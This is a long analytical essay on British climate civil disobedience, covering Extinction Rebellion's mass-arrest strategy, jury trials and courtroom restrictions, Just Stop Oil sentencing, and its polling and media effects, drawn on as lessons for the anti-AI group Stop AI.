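In March 2019, about 400 protesters poured 200 liters of red paint on the ground outside Downing Street, according to *Extremism Rebellion*, a hostile report by Wilson and Walton for the think tank Policy Exchange. Hallam had expected that the police would have to make arrests. They made none, and he concluded that the authorities wanted to deny the campaign publicity. His dilemma only works if the protest is too disruptive for the police to wait until everyone leaves.

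### Eleven days in April

Extinction Rebellion's protest in London began on April 15, 2019. *Restricting Rebellion* (2019), a report by the police-monitoring group Netpol, records five occupied sites and 11 days of protest. Wilson and Walton list the sites as Oxford Circus, Marble Arch, Waterloo Bridge, Parliament Square and Piccadilly Circus. Protesters parked a pink boat at Oxford Circus and used it as a stage for a street party. They turned Waterloo Bridge into a community garden, according to DeSmog's *Rebels With a Cause* (2019).

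The police made 1,148 arrests of 1,076 people, according to figures that Saunders and colleagues obtained. (News reports at the time gave 1,130.) The police averaged about 100 arrests a day, a tenth of the number in Hallam's example. Around 900 people eventually faced charges, nearly all for minor public order offenses.

The campaign strained the police. Wilson and Walton report that the force deployed 10,000 officers over two weeks at an extra cost of £16 million, and that shops lost an estimated £12 million in the first week. But the police did not have to choose between mass arrests and mass disruption. They tolerated the occupations at first, which drew heavy criticism, and then cleared the sites gradually. The organizers ended the protest themselves on April 25.

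A cabinet minister met campaign representatives soon afterward, and on May 1 the House of Commons approved a motion declaring a climate emergency.

### October: the ban and Canning Town

Extinction Rebellion returned on October 7, and the police arrested protesters at about twice the April rate. *Extinction Rebellion banned from protesting in London* (Thompson, 2019) reports more than 1,400 arrests by October 14, or about 200 a day. By 8 a.m. on October 16, with three days of protest left, the total was 1,642 (Climate Home News, 2019).

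On the evening of October 14, the police ordered every assembly linked to the protest, anywhere in London, to stop by 9 p.m. They relied on section 14 of the Public Order Act 1986, which lets officers restrict public assemblies. Some activists took the order as a sign that the authorities were "really starting to take us seriously" (Chakelian, 2019, *What happens now the police have banned Extinction Rebellion protests in London*).

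The ban also brought the campaign new defenders. AOL's *Extinction Rebellion arrest tally rises as group starts legal fight against ban* (2019) reported that Diane Abbott, Labour's spokeswoman on home affairs, called the ban contrary to Britain's traditions of free speech and policing by consent. The writer George Monbiot, arrested for defying the ban, thanked the police for uniting environmentalists with people who cared about human rights. Hallam had predicted that repression would backfire in this way. But these new allies were defending the right to protest and had not necessarily accepted the campaign's climate demands.

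In November the High Court ruled that the ban was unlawful, because separate gatherings across a city are not a single assembly under section 14. According to the London Assembly's *Unlawful protest ban order issued against Extinction Rebellion*, the deputy commissioner first told an Assembly member that he had approved the ban, and later said the commanders running the operation had made the decision.

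By then the campaign had damaged itself. On the morning of October 17, protesters climbed onto an Underground train at Canning Town, in a working-class part of east London, and stopped it from leaving. Commuters dragged a man off the roof, and some kicked him. Many members had opposed the action beforehand, but nobody had the authority to stop it, because any group that accepted Extinction Rebellion's principles could act in its name. Carvalho and Gardner cite the blockade as an example of how such a loose structure makes controversial actions hard to prevent. The train was also a poor target for a climate protest because it was electric public transport.

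### What the arrests achieved

Parliament's declaration was the campaign's clearest political success. Wilson and Walton, who wanted politicians to shun the group, complained that it rewarded mass lawbreaking. But the motion came from the Labour opposition, passed without a formal vote, and was not binding. In June 2019 the government committed in law to reaching net zero by 2050, 25 years later than Extinction Rebellion demanded. In October 2018, two weeks before the campaign launched, the government had asked its advisers to consider such a target. Parliamentary committees also convened a citizens' assembly on climate in 2020, which had about a hundred members and could only advise.

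Public concern about the environment rose too. In YouGov's regular poll on the most important issues facing Britain, about a quarter of respondents put the environment in their top three in the weeks after the April protest, which was a record. Extinction Rebellion's effect on this is hard to separate from that of other events. The United Nations climate panel had published an alarming report in October 2018. Greta Thunberg's school strikes, which she began alone outside the Swedish parliament in the summer of 2018, involved around six million people by September 2019.

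During the 11-day occupation, which began on April 15, the BBC broadcast David Attenborough's film on climate change (April 18) and Thunberg spoke to members of Parliament (April 23). Even a careful comparison of people interviewed just before and just after the occupation would therefore not separate the effects of these events from that of the occupation.

The police made at least 40 percent more arrests in October than in April, yet the government made no comparable concession. Sian Vaughan, a retired head teacher arrested in both months, wrote in an afterword to the survey by Saunders and colleagues that she felt despair at how little politicians and the mainstream media had responded. The comparison is imperfect because Brexit was dominating Parliament in October. Still, it suggests that the number of arrests mattered less than Hallam thought, and that the novelty of the first occupation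 and the attention climate was already getting mattered more.

The effect on the movement itself is easier to see. An online appeal raised about £131,000 between October 2018 and the end of January 2019. The next one had raised almost £597,000 from more than 12,000 contributors by that summer, and Wilson and Walton attribute the increase largely to the April protest. Carvalho and Gardner found that new local groups formed in surges, including one in spring 2019. By June 2021 there were 1,165 groups in 79 countries. Arrests and the spectacle around them did recruit people, as Hallam had said they would, but the recruits formed local groups over months, while his plan needed people to replace arrested protesters on the same streets within days.

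### Who took part, and what they thought they were doing

Saunders and colleagues interviewed 303 people at the two London protests and received 232 completed questionnaires. They also gathered details of 213 people charged after April. About half of those who answered had attended five or fewer demonstrations in their lives, and a tenth had never attended one. In the 94 hearings where defendants pleaded guilty and the court discussed their records, only two defendants had earlier convictions for protest.

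In other respects the protesters were typical environmentalists. About 85 percent had a degree or were studying for one, and almost none had voted Conservative. They were not especially young, and people aged 56 and over made up a larger share of the defendants than of the crowd. One woman born in 1942 told the court that her generation's complacency had led to the emergency, so she should be prepared for arrest. These were the kind of sympathetic defendants Hallam wanted, but most of them appeared before magistrates, who sit without a jury. Blackler writes in *Sid's Sandwich* that the authorities prosecuted more than 2,000 of the group's protesters in three years and that only a handful of the cases went before juries.

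Of the respondents, 99.5 percent said they were there to put pressure on politicians, and 87 percent disagreed that governments could be relied on to solve environmental problems. These views are compatible if one believes, roughly as the founders did, that governments act only when forced to.

Farrer, Doyle and Smith (2023), in *Goals, Strategies, and Tactics*, argue that Extinction Rebellion was new because it tried to make business as usual too difficult to continue, whereas earlier environmental organizations had tried to show politicians that voters cared. In April 2020 the researchers asked the group's members to rate tactics from 0 to 4. For influencing policy, confrontational tactics such as demonstrations averaged 2.92 and conventional ones such as lobbying 2.36. Of the 114 people who answered a question about getting arrested at protests, 98 percent supported it.

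The evidence for their argument is thin. They sent the survey to about 180,000 email addresses and got 138 replies, presumably from unusually committed members. Respondents also rated confrontational tactics higher for expressing their views (3.17) than for changing policy. They clearly believed in disruption, but the figures do not show that they valued it mainly as a way of imposing costs.

### Who can afford an arrest

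For someone who works with children or in social care, even a minor conviction can show up in a background check and threaten their job. For people from communities with a history of aggressive policing, contact with the police may be dangerous. Extinction Rebellion's friendliness toward officers made this worse. Farrer and colleagues describe how members took flowers to a police station to thank the staff for their professionalism, which alienated many people of color.

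In police data on 1,143 of the April arrests, 1,089 people stated their ethnicity. Of these, 95 percent were white, 11 were Asian and 5 were Black. At the 2011 census, 86 percent of people in England and Wales were white, and London was far more diverse. Carvalho and Gardner caution that the arrest figures may make the movement look whiter than it was, because people of color may have come but avoided arrest, which would strengthen the criticism. Women were a majority of the crowd but a minority of those charged, perhaps partly because more of them had children or relatives to look after.

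The movement usually answered that people with less to lose should take the risk for everyone else. A defendant born in 1944 told the court that retired people should act on behalf of the young, who could not risk criminal records. Vaughan wrote that being white, middle-class and retired made arrest relatively safe for her, which was all the more reason to risk it. Others could attend without being arrested, and many did. Some local groups added a demand for racial justice.

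This is a reasonable reply to the charge of unfairness, but a weaker defence of the strategy, which depended on large numbers of people and which Hallam had intended to reach well beyond the usual environmentalists. If only people with secure lives can take the central role, fewer people can volunteer for arrest, and the public sees a movement of comfortable people.

Fear further reduces the number of people willing to be arrested. Extinction Rebellion summarizes a survey of its own mailing list in which just over 10 percent of respondents had been arrested. Fear of punishment discouraged those who had not, while those who had seemed more willing to escalate. The survey may overstate that willingness, because people who gave up activism after an arrest would be less likely to stay on the list and answer. If the finding is right, a campaign of arrests makes the people who have been arrested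 more willing to escalate but deters the newcomers it needs.

### The turn away from disruption

The pandemic stopped the mass protests in 2020, and the movement never regained its momentum. On December 31, 2022, under the headline "We quit", Extinction Rebellion announced that it would stop using public disruption as its main tactic. It wanted to "prioritise attendance over arrest and relationships over roadblocks" (quoted in Carvalho and Gardner). The group said that very little had changed despite its efforts, and that gathering large numbers of people had become a radical act now that the government was criminalizing protest. Earlier that year, Parliament had made it possible to jail people for blocking a road, an offense that had previously carried only a fine.

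In April 2023 Extinction Rebellion held a four-day demonstration around Parliament with the support of about 200 other organizations. Tens of thousands of people came, but the government did not respond to the group's demands. Since then the group has mixed lawful marches with smaller disruptive protests against companies, including insurers of fossil fuel projects and an airport for private jets. Some people who wanted to keep blocking roads had already moved to newer groups such as Just Stop Oil.

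The gentler approach has had no obvious benefits. Carvalho and Gardner cite an analysis of British newspapers that found coverage became no more favorable after the announcement. The number of local groups in Britain fell from 420 in June 2021 to 230 in May 2024, though some of the drop probably came from removing inactive groups from the list. Hallam, who later went to prison over a different campaign, has also changed his emphasis. Planet Critical's *Who Will Lead the Future* introduces him as moving from civil disobedience toward building a mass movement.

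### Thousands of people and twenty

Stop AI borrowed much of this method, but on a scale that Hallam considered too small. He wrote that dramatic actions can be effective, but only once thousands of people are ready for civil disobedience. He thought small, high-risk protests by environmental groups had achieved almost nothing.

In April 2019 the police made 1,148 arrests, an average of 1.07 per person arrested. Almost everyone could therefore sit down once, accept a minor charge and go back to work. Twenty people would each have to be arrested about 57 times to reach the same total, and a court would jail them long before that. They also wouldn't fill the cells, because a city police force can process twenty people in an afternoon.

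Extinction Rebellion also had many potential recruits. More than half of those surveyed in October had at some point belonged to Greenpeace, and nearly half to Friends of the Earth. Saunders and colleagues conclude that the movement was strong because it mobilized people who already accepted the cause and were frustrated with ordinary politics. Older organizations, schools and scientists had spent decades persuading them. Opponents of AI have polls in their favor, but few people have spent years giving money, attending meetings and changing their habits because AI might cause human extinction.

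## British climate trials: what juries were allowed to hear

Most of the Extinction Rebellion protesters who went to court were not tried by a jury. The few who were had usually damaged property, and some of them were acquitted. *XR activists win 11 acquittals* (Polden, 2021) reports 11 acquittals in three trials in April and May 2021. Over the next five years, judges and government lawyers restricted what such defendants could tell a jury, and longer sentences made it riskier to seek an acquittal from one.

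### Shell and HSBC

On April 15, 2019, the first day of the London occupation, seven protesters poured fake oil, broke glass and sprayed graffiti at Shell's headquarters. Prosecutors charged them with causing more than £25,000 of criminal damage. Six stood trial two years later at Southwark Crown Court. The seventh had pleaded guilty, which one of the others said she did only because of childcare problems. She received a conditional discharge, which meant she would not be punished unless she offended again.

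Judge Gregory Perrins ruled out a necessity defense from the start. But the six defendants represented themselves and, according to Real Media's *Jury acquits Shell window smashers*, were still able to explain climate science to the jurors and accuse Shell of complicity. They argued that the damage was a proportionate response to a company causing injury and death. BBC News reported that Perrins then told the jurors that five of the six had no defense in law, even if their actions were "morally justified". The jurors asked to see the oath they had sworn, and after just over seven hours they acquitted all six.

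The verdict for those five defendants looks like jury nullification, which English lawyers usually call jury equity. Jurors in England may not reveal their deliberations, so outsiders don't know whether the climate evidence persuaded them or they simply liked the defendants.

The sixth, James "Sid" Saunders, did have a defense. The Criminal Damage Act 1971 excuses people who honestly believe, even unreasonably, that the owner would have consented to the damage if the owner had known of it "and its circumstances". Saunders said he believed that Shell's employees and shareholders would have consented. This defense suited climate protesters because they could present the climate crisis as the circumstance the owner had failed to grasp, and then describe it to the jury at length. It also worked for people who had used a fire engine to spray the Treasury with fake blood in October 2019, at a reported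 cost of £18,000. A jury acquitted five of the six and could not agree on the other, according to Garden Court Chambers' *Extinction Rebellion protestors cleared of criminal damage to Treasury building*.

The HSBC trial in November 2023 involved far more money. Nine women had broken windows at the bank's London headquarters, and the bank put the damage at just over half a million pounds. According to Extinction Rebellion UK's own account, *Jury finds women who broke HSBC windows 'not guilty'* (2023), Judge Bartle initially allowed three defenses: necessity, protection of property, and belief in consent. He ruled out the first two only after the jurors had heard all of the women's evidence. The jurors also asked for an explanation of the Paris climate agreement and for information on what the government had done about the crisis.

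Clare Farrell, a founder of Extinction Rebellion, told Dazed that she had dismissed her lawyer just before the closing speeches so she could address the jury herself. She argued that HSBC's staff and shareholders could not know how deadly the projects they funded were, because otherwise a great many of them would have to be sociopaths. The jury acquitted all nine women in about two hours. Extinction Rebellion said the verdict vindicated them, but the jurors only had to think it possible that the women honestly believed HSBC would have consented. They did not have to agree that it would have, or that breaking the windows was right.

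### Forbidden subjects

By the time of the HSBC verdict, another judge had jailed defendants for telling a jury why they had protested. Insulate Britain blocked motorways and other roads in 2021 to demand that the government insulate the country's homes. Prosecutors charged many of its members with public nuisance, an offense to which the defense of belief in consent does not apply. At Inner London Crown Court, Judge Silas Reid ruled out the other defenses they proposed and forbade them to explain their motives to the jury. They could not mention climate change, insulation or fuel poverty (being unable to afford heating).

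David Nixon, a care worker, did so anyway in his closing speech. According to Real Media's *Contempt for justice*, the judge cleared the court, later told the jurors to disregard what they had heard, and sentenced Nixon to eight weeks in prison for contempt. The jury convicted him and his co-defendants of the original charge. Ekklesia reported that Nixon had refused to apologize.

Giovanna Lewis, a town councillor, and Amy Pritchard, a horticultural worker, knew about Nixon's sentence when they defied the same judge a few weeks later. They were on trial for gluing themselves to a road in the City of London, and had chosen to be tried by a jury rather than magistrates. The jury could not reach a verdict, but both women admitted contempt for what they had said in court, and Reid jailed them for seven weeks, half to be spent in custody.

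ITV News' *Insulate Britain protesters jailed for seven weeks for mentioning climate change* (2023) quotes Reid's reasons. He thought the women had tried either to "manipulate" the jurors into acquitting them despite being sure of their guilt, or to continue the protest inside the courtroom. He said nobody could rely on the courts if people ignored the rules whenever they felt entitled to. Lewis replied that she was astonished a British judge would want to criminalize the words "fuel poverty" and "climate crisis".

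Juries could still acquit despite the bans. In December 2022, under similar restrictions, a jury had unanimously acquitted three other people who took part in the same roadblock as Lewis and Pritchard. Those jurors may have guessed the motive, since the group's name was also its demand.

The bans did not become standard practice. Lewis later wrote that other Insulate Britain trials were going ahead without them, and that she expected the judge at her 2025 retrial to let her explain herself. She and Pritchard dropped their appeal against the contempt finding on their lawyers' advice, so they never got a ruling on whether Reid had been entitled to impose the ban.

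### The placard

On March 27, 2023, Trudi Warner, a retired social worker, stood near the entrance jurors used at Reid's court. She held a handwritten placard telling them they had an absolute right to acquit according to their conscience. The Solicitor General, a senior government lawyer, asked the High Court for permission to bring contempt proceedings against her.

In April 2024, in *HM Solicitor General v Warner*, the High Court judge Mr Justice Saini refused to let the contempt case against Trudi Warner go ahead. He described her as in essence "a human billboard", because security footage showed that she had not spoken to jurors or got in their way. Her message closely resembled the wording of a plaque inside the Old Bailey, London's best-known criminal court. The plaque honors jurors who in 1670 refused to convict two Quaker preachers, even after the court locked them up without food.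 One of the jurors went to a higher court, which ruled that jurors could not be punished for their verdict. In 2005 Britain's highest court confirmed that a judge may never order a jury to convict.

Warner's victory did not help defendants much, because lawyers on both sides accepted that nobody taking part in a trial may tell the jury about its power to acquit on conscience or invite jurors to use it. Nixon's lawyer could not have told the jury what Warner was free to say outside the court.

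Even the right to tell jurors outside court that they can acquit in defiance of the law is now in doubt. In *Rosemary Webster & Ors v The King* (2026), three Court of Appeal judges declined to treat Saini's decision as a sound guide. They noted that he had apparently not considered a law that makes it a crime for jurors to show that they intend to decide a case on anything but the evidence. They accepted that juries have this freedom, because no judge can order a conviction or punish jurors for an acquittal. But they thought it was incompatible with the jurors' oath, and that a rule against mentioning it in court "hides" the conflict without resolving it.

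Lawyers have also come under pressure. *Victory for Palestine Action Lawyer Accused of Contempt of Court* (Carroll, 2026) describes how a judge tried to have the barrister Rajiv Menon punished for his closing speech in the trial of activists who had broken into an Israeli-owned weapons facility. The judge had barred him from mentioning jury equity. Menon won his appeal in May 2026, partly on the procedural ground that the High Court had no power to take up the matter unless the Attorney General, the government's chief legal adviser, applied for it (Garden Court Chambers, *Contempt of Court*, 2026). That ground does not give other barristers permission to tell juries about jury equity.

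### What counts as a circumstance

Government lawyers also challenged the defense of belief in consent. In 2020 a group called Beyond Politics, which grew out of Extinction Rebellion, threw pink paint at the offices of four charities and four political parties. The repairs cost about £36,500. One defendant, whom the courts call C, testified that the offices' occupants would have consented to the damage if they had been "emotionally engaged" with the climate crisis, and a jury acquitted her. The Attorney General could not appeal against the acquittal, but could ask the Court of Appeal to settle the law for later trials.

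The Court of Appeal answered in March 2024, in *Attorney General's Reference on a Point of Law No. 1 of 2023* (2024). The judges based much of their reasoning on the word "its" in the phrase "damage and its circumstances". The circumstances must be the damage's, not the defendant's. Suppose a stranger breaks a car window to free a child on a hot day. The child's danger is a circumstance of the damage, and the stranger can reasonably say that the owner would have agreed. For paint thrown at an office, the circumstances include the time, the place, the extent of the damage and the fact that it was a protest about climate change. They do not include how serious climate change is or how urgently someone needs to act, so evidence about the causes and effects of climate change is inadmissible under this defense.

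The judges also required the defendant to believe that the owner would have consented at the time of the damage. A belief that the damage would shock the owner into agreeing afterward is not enough.

The barrister Jegatheeswaran (2024) concluded in *Climate protests and juries* that the ruling restricts the defense for protesters but does not remove it entirely. A trial that ended two weeks before the ruling shows how narrow the remaining defense is. Five women had broken windows at the London offices of JPMorgan Chase, another large funder of fossil fuels. As one example, Reid told the jury that a woman was guilty if she thought the shareholders would have consented to the damage only if they had shared her knowledge and opinions about climate change. As another, he said she was not guilty if she honestly thought they would have consented on learning that she was trying to draw attention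 to the bank and to her belief that it had to change.

Few people who break a bank's windows could honestly believe the second of these. One of the women had told the police that the bank knew "full well" what it was doing. As the appeal judges later pointed out, a company willing to have its windows broken as a warning would already be aware of the problem. The jury convicted all five. Reid jailed one of them, Pritchard, for ten months and suspended the other sentences.

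But another jury acquitted six doctors and nurses who had cracked windows at the same bank in July 2022, although the judge had withdrawn every available defense. The verdict was unanimous and followed a first trial in June 2024 in which the jury could not agree, according to Garden Court Chambers' *Extinction Rebellion medics unanimously acquitted despite defences being withdrawn*. The five women were convicted even though they had a defense. The rulings probably reduced the chance of acquittal, but we can't tell by how much from these trials, because they are the ones that campaigners and lawyers chose to publicize.

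### Should jurors hear the motive?

The judges' case for restricting such trials is older than the climate movement. In 2006 Lord Hoffmann, ruling on protesters who had damaged property at military bases, complained of "litigation as the continuation of protest by other means". He thought civil disobedience had a long and honorable history in Britain, but he described a bargain in which protesters act with restraint and accept their punishment, and the authorities also show restraint and consider the protesters' motives when sentencing them. Defendants go outside that bargain when they ask a court to rule on their cause and use it as a platform to address the media.

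Another argument for judges telling every jury to ignore the cause is that this at least applies the same rule to popular and unpopular protesters. If jurors may acquit people because they support the cause, they may also convict others who did the same thing for a cause they dislike.

Defendants reply that jurors cannot judge an act fairly if they do not know what it was for. Pritchard gave the Court of Appeal an open letter whose signatories said they could not "switch off" their conscience for jury duty. Good Law Project, the campaigning group that supported her and Lewis, called the jailing of defendants for stating their motives draconian in *Silencing of protesters*. Defendants can also cite a respectable constitutional tradition. The judge Patrick Devlin wrote in 1956 that juries protect the public from laws that ordinary people find unjust. In 2001 an official review proposed a law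 declaring that jurors have no right to acquit in defiance of the law, but Parliament did not enact it.

The judges have the better argument about what counts as a defense, since otherwise a sincere belief in almost any cause would excuse almost any damage. But that argument does not justify imprisoning defendants for mentioning their cause. Saini thought a short direction from the judge was enough to counter any effect of Warner's placard. A speech from the dock is more powerful than a placard, but a judge can respond in the same way, by telling jurors that the motive is no defense. Perrins did that at the Shell trial and the jury acquitted anyway, which is presumably the outcome Reid wanted to avoid.

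Some courts now admit a little climate evidence but limit its use. Five Just Stop Oil supporters stood trial in 2025 over a plan to break into Heathrow Airport. They said they had wanted only publicity and had expected the police to arrest them before they disrupted anything. The prosecution and defense gave the jury an agreed statement of facts about the climate emergency, but the judge told jurors that their own opinions on climate change were irrelevant. The jury convicted them by 11 to 1.

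Just Stop Oil accuses the judge of engineering the conviction by telling the jury to ignore the evidence (*Heathrow Five lose appeal against convictions for planning Heathrow action*, 2026). The Court of Appeal found instead that her direction concerned only the jurors' opinions (Solicitors Journal, *Rosa Hicks and others*, 2026).

Both sides in that trial accepted that the danger was real. People who fear extinction from AI could not count on the same agreement, and the British cases suggest it would help them less than they might hope. The judges excluded climate evidence because they thought it irrelevant to the charge, not false.

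### Years in prison

In July 2024 Judge Christopher Hehir sentenced Roger Hallam, the Extinction Rebellion founder, to five years in prison and four other Just Stop Oil organizers to four years each, after a jury convicted them of conspiring to cause a public nuisance. They had used a video call to recruit people to climb the gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, which more than 45 people did over four days in November 2022. Hallam had hoped for total gridlock, and the protest delayed about 709,000 vehicles and cost the economy an estimated £770,000. Just Stop Oil said the sentences were the harshest for peaceful protest in English history. Hehir told the five that they had crossed the line from "concerned campaigner to fanatic", as quoted in ABC News' *British climate protesters who plotted highway shutdown given record harsh prison sentences*.

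Four of the five had also tried to use the trial as a platform. Hehir said they had set about "turning the proceedings themselves into a direct action protest". He told them he would not punish them for this, but he cited Hallam's conduct at trial as a reason for not believing that Hallam had changed. He told another defendant, Daniel Shaw, that he would get no credit for the prospect of rehabilitation because of his behavior.

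In March 2025 the Court of Appeal cut all five sentences. Hallam's fell to four years, Shaw's and Louise Lancaster's to three, and Lucia Whittaker de Abreu's and Cressida Gethin's to two and a half. Gethin had been 20 at the time, and Whittaker de Abreu had not disrupted the trial or offended since. The judges said in *R v Hallam and Others* (2025) that Hehir had given no weight to the defendants' conscience, which can reduce a sentence even when it is no defense. They gave it only a little weight themselves, because Hallam had said openly that he wanted to force the government to act, not just persuade it.

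The result was limited. The court ruled on 16 appeals from four Just Stop Oil cases and dismissed ten. It reduced only the sentences of the five organizers and of Gaie Delap, one of the climbers, whose sentence fell from 20 months to 18. Greenpeace UK (2025), which had intervened in the case, still called it an important win.

According to the judgment, the defendants' own lawyer had volunteered that they expected to spend at least some time in prison. The judges took this as proof that short sentences had not deterred them. A campaign that advertises its willingness to go to jail therefore gives judges a reason to impose longer terms. By the summer of 2025, 11 Just Stop Oil protesters were in prison, and spokeswoman Mel Carrington said that "all our most radical people" were there (quoted in Index on Censorship's *Just Stop Oil climate protests feel the chill* (2025)).

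### Two students in Oxford

A small case from September 2026 shows how these pressures combine. In October 2023, Daniel Knorr, an Oxford student, and Noah Crane sprayed orange paint from a fire extinguisher onto the Radcliffe Camera, a historic university library building. Cleaning it cost £2,984.83. Just Stop Oil (2026) gives the only detailed account of what followed.

Before the trial, Judge Gledhill ruled out both defenses the two men had proposed: belief in consent, and the argument that a conviction would interfere disproportionately with their right to protest. According to Just Stop Oil, he suggested that he would be able to suspend their sentences if they pleaded guilty and saved the court's time, but that they might go to prison if a jury convicted them. English judges routinely give shorter sentences for guilty pleas, and may tell defendants who ask what the maximum sentence would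 be if they pleaded guilty. But the leading case, *R v Goodyear* (2005), normally limits them to stating that maximum, because comparing it with the sentence after a trial, as Gledhill reportedly did, can put unfair pressure on a defendant.

Crane pleaded guilty and said afterward that he did so because he had no respect for the procedure. Knorr went to trial and represented himself, because his barrister had no defense left to argue and withdrew. He told the jury about his fears for the climate and urged them to read an academic paper on the subject that was among the exhibits. He also told them that, in a trial Gledhill had overseen, a jury had acquitted protesters at King's College London although they had no legal defense. This came very close to telling jurors about their power to acquit, and Just Stop Oil does not report any attempt to punish him for it.

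The jury convicted him after three hours. Gledhill suspended his sentence anyway:

| | Crane (pleaded guilty) | Knorr (convicted by the jury) |
|---|---|---|
| Suspended prison sentence | 16 weeks | 20 weeks |
| Unpaid work | 120 hours | 150 hours |
| Costs | £1,500 | £4,000 |

Knorr's speech to the jury therefore had relatively minor consequences for him, but he could not have known that when he chose to make it. Once a defendant chooses to go to court, the judge decides what the jury may hear and what it may do about it. Knorr had also waited almost three years to speak. The Shell defendants waited about two years, and the HSBC defendants longer. A group that expects AGI within a year or two might not get a verdict before it arrives.

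Defendants may also lose some of their choice about who tries them. In December 2025 the justice secretary, David Lammy, announced plans to reduce the backlog in the criminal courts of England and Wales by having judges sit without a jury when the likely sentence is three years or less. He also proposed to end defendants' right to insist on a jury in cases that magistrates can hear. Lewis and Pritchard used that right to put their case to a jury, and would not have had it under Lammy's plan.

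## Just Stop Oil and public reaction to small disruptive groups

Stop AI's main evidence that a few people can win is Just Stop Oil, whose organizers Judge Hehir jailed in 2024. In August 2024, Stop AI wrote that Just Stop Oil had "successfully pressured the UK parliament" over oil and gas licenses. Britain did adopt the policy Just Stop Oil had demanded, but Parliament had not voted for it when Stop AI made this claim. The policy came from the Labour government elected that July, and the evidence that the protests caused it is weak.

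### The demand and the policy

Just Stop Oil started in early 2022 to demand that the government stop licensing new oil, gas and coal projects. Its members first occupied oil depots and blockaded trucks to disrupt the industry (Waging Nonviolence, 2023). Later they moved to roads, museums and sports events, where they mostly disrupted the public.

| Date | Just Stop Oil | Oil and gas policy |
|---|---|---|
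| May 2021 | | International Energy Agency publishes a path to net zero with no new oil and gas fields beyond those already approved |
| April 2022 | Blockades of oil depots begin | |
| October 2022 | Two members throw soup at Van Gogh's *Sunflowers* | Conservative government opens a new licensing round |
| November 2022 | Members climb gantries over the M25 | |
| January 2023 | | Labour's leader, Keir Starmer, speaks against new North Sea fields |
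| June 2023 | | Starmer confirms that a Labour government would issue no new licenses |
| July 2023 | Protests at Wimbledon and the Proms | Prime Minister Rishi Sunak promises hundreds of new licenses |
| July 4, 2024 | | Labour wins the general election after repeating its promise in its manifesto |
| March 2025 | The group announces the end of its disruptive protests and says it has won | |

The events are compatible with Stop AI's account, since Labour made its promise after many months of protest and the promise closely matched Just Stop Oil's demand. But the idea was older than the group. Denmark stopped offering new licenses in 2020, and Labour opposed Cambo, a proposed oil field near Shetland, in 2021. Labour could have adopted the policy without the protests.

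The Conservatives, who governed for most of the campaign, did the opposite of what the protesters wanted by awarding about 80 licenses from the round that opened in October 2022. They also used the protests to attack Labour, which the energy secretary, Grant Shapps, called the "political wing of Just Stop Oil". Starmer and his finance spokeswoman, Rachel Reeves, called the group "pathetic". Labour may still have taken up an idea that the group had made prominent, but it plainly did not want voters to think it had.

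*Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) looks for the group's influence in newspapers and polls. The number of British articles mentioning oil or gas licenses rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 in August. Coverage of licensing rose and fell with coverage of Just Stop Oil, often slightly later, and the researchers think this was probably not a coincidence. They may be right, but the two main parties had taken opposite positions on licenses that summer and Sunak made his promise on July 31, which alone would have produced heavy coverage in August.

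The researchers conclude that the protests helped put licensing on the agenda and forced politicians to address it in public. They say nobody can know whether any party would have taken a different position without Just Stop Oil, and in that sense they call the group "neither effective nor counterproductive". Testimony from the people who wrote Labour's policy would be better evidence than article counts.

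Stop AI is right that far less than 1 percent of the population took part, since 1 percent of Britain is about 680,000 people. But about 9.7 million people voted for the party that made the policy, and in May 2023 more of the public supported a ban on new licenses than opposed one. The policy was also easy to carry out, because a minister only has to decline to issue licenses. Companies kept the licenses they already had, and in November 2025 the government said it would allow some new drilling next to existing fields. Stop AI, by contrast, wants a government to close companies and destroy their products.

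### What the public noticed

A protest can change how much attention an issue gets, how worried people are about it, which policies they support, or what they are willing to do themselves. One of these often changes without the others, and Just Stop Oil's record differs greatly across the four.

The group was very good at getting attention. Extinction Rebellion's lawful demonstration in April 2023 drew at least a hundred times as many people as Just Stop Oil's largest protest, yet newspapers wrote more about Just Stop Oil that month. Court cases also drew coverage, which jumped in July 2024 when Hehir sentenced the five organizers. In July 2023, after the protests at matches and tournaments, 427 sports articles mentioned climate change, compared with a monthly average of 157.

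Few people knew what Just Stop Oil wanted. When Berglund and colleagues surveyed 250 people in late July 2023, 83 percent had heard of the group, but only 17 people, or 7 percent, could say with reasonable accuracy that it opposed new fossil fuel production rather than demanding an immediate end to all oil use. The sample was not representative, but the gap is too large for that to matter much. The group's name makes the mistake easy. Stop AI's name is misleading in the same way, since the group says it would allow some specialized tools.

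Part of the explanation is that reporters quoted activists less often over time. In a sample of articles from April 2022, the great majority quoted an activist. By June 2023 the proportion had roughly halved, and reporters were quoting annoyed members of the public and politicians more often. Even in the sympathetic *Guardian*, 19 of 27 articles stated the demand clearly in the first month, compared with 2 of 34 in June 2023. The *Daily Mail*, which covered the group more than any other paper, used the word "eco-zealots" in about a third of its articles about the group over two years. The same paper described people who sawed down traffic cameras in protest against a London pollution charge as "vigilantes" and quoted admirers who called them heroes. De Kleer, De Vries and van Teutem found a similar bias in an experiment in the Netherlands, where people supported the same protest action more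 when the protesters opposed environmental policy than when they favoured it.

Concern about climate change hardly changed. It was already high, with 82 percent of people in the researchers' main survey agreeing that the issue was important. Only 16 percent had a favorable view of Just Stop Oil. The figure was 33 percent among Labour voters and 4 percent among Conservative voters.

Support for the policy fell at first. The public went from favoring a ban on new licenses in May 2023 to opposing one in July, and a poll on July 31 found that 42 percent thought issuing new licenses was right and 27 percent thought it was wrong. By February 2025 opinion had returned to roughly where it began. The researchers doubt that the protesters caused the drop, because most people did not know what the protesters were demanding and because the change came mainly from people who had voted Conservative in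 2019. Those voters were probably following their own party, which argued that new drilling would make Britain less dependent on Russia. Labour supporters moved slightly toward favoring a ban.

Labour therefore kept its promise while the public was turning against it. If Just Stop Oil influenced the party, it did not do so by winning over the average voter.

People's views on punishment also depended on who was being punished. In a 2023 survey, before any mention of Just Stop Oil, 29 percent thought prison was appropriate for a nonviolent but disruptive protest such as blocking a road, while 39 percent wanted a minor punishment or none. A year later, most of the British public approved of the harsh sentences given to Just Stop Oil's members, although Roger Hallam had expected onlookers to respect people who suffered for a belief.

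### Do radicals help moderates?

Activists often defend unpopular protests by appealing to the radical flank effect, which is how a movement's more disruptive groups affect support for its moderate ones. The effect can be positive, if the moderates look reasonable by comparison, or negative, if the public blames them for what the radicals do. The sociologist Herbert Haines introduced the term in 1984. According to Waging Nonviolence (2022), he studied donations to seven major American civil rights organizations between 1952 and 1970 and found that white donors gave more to moderate organizations as others became more radical.

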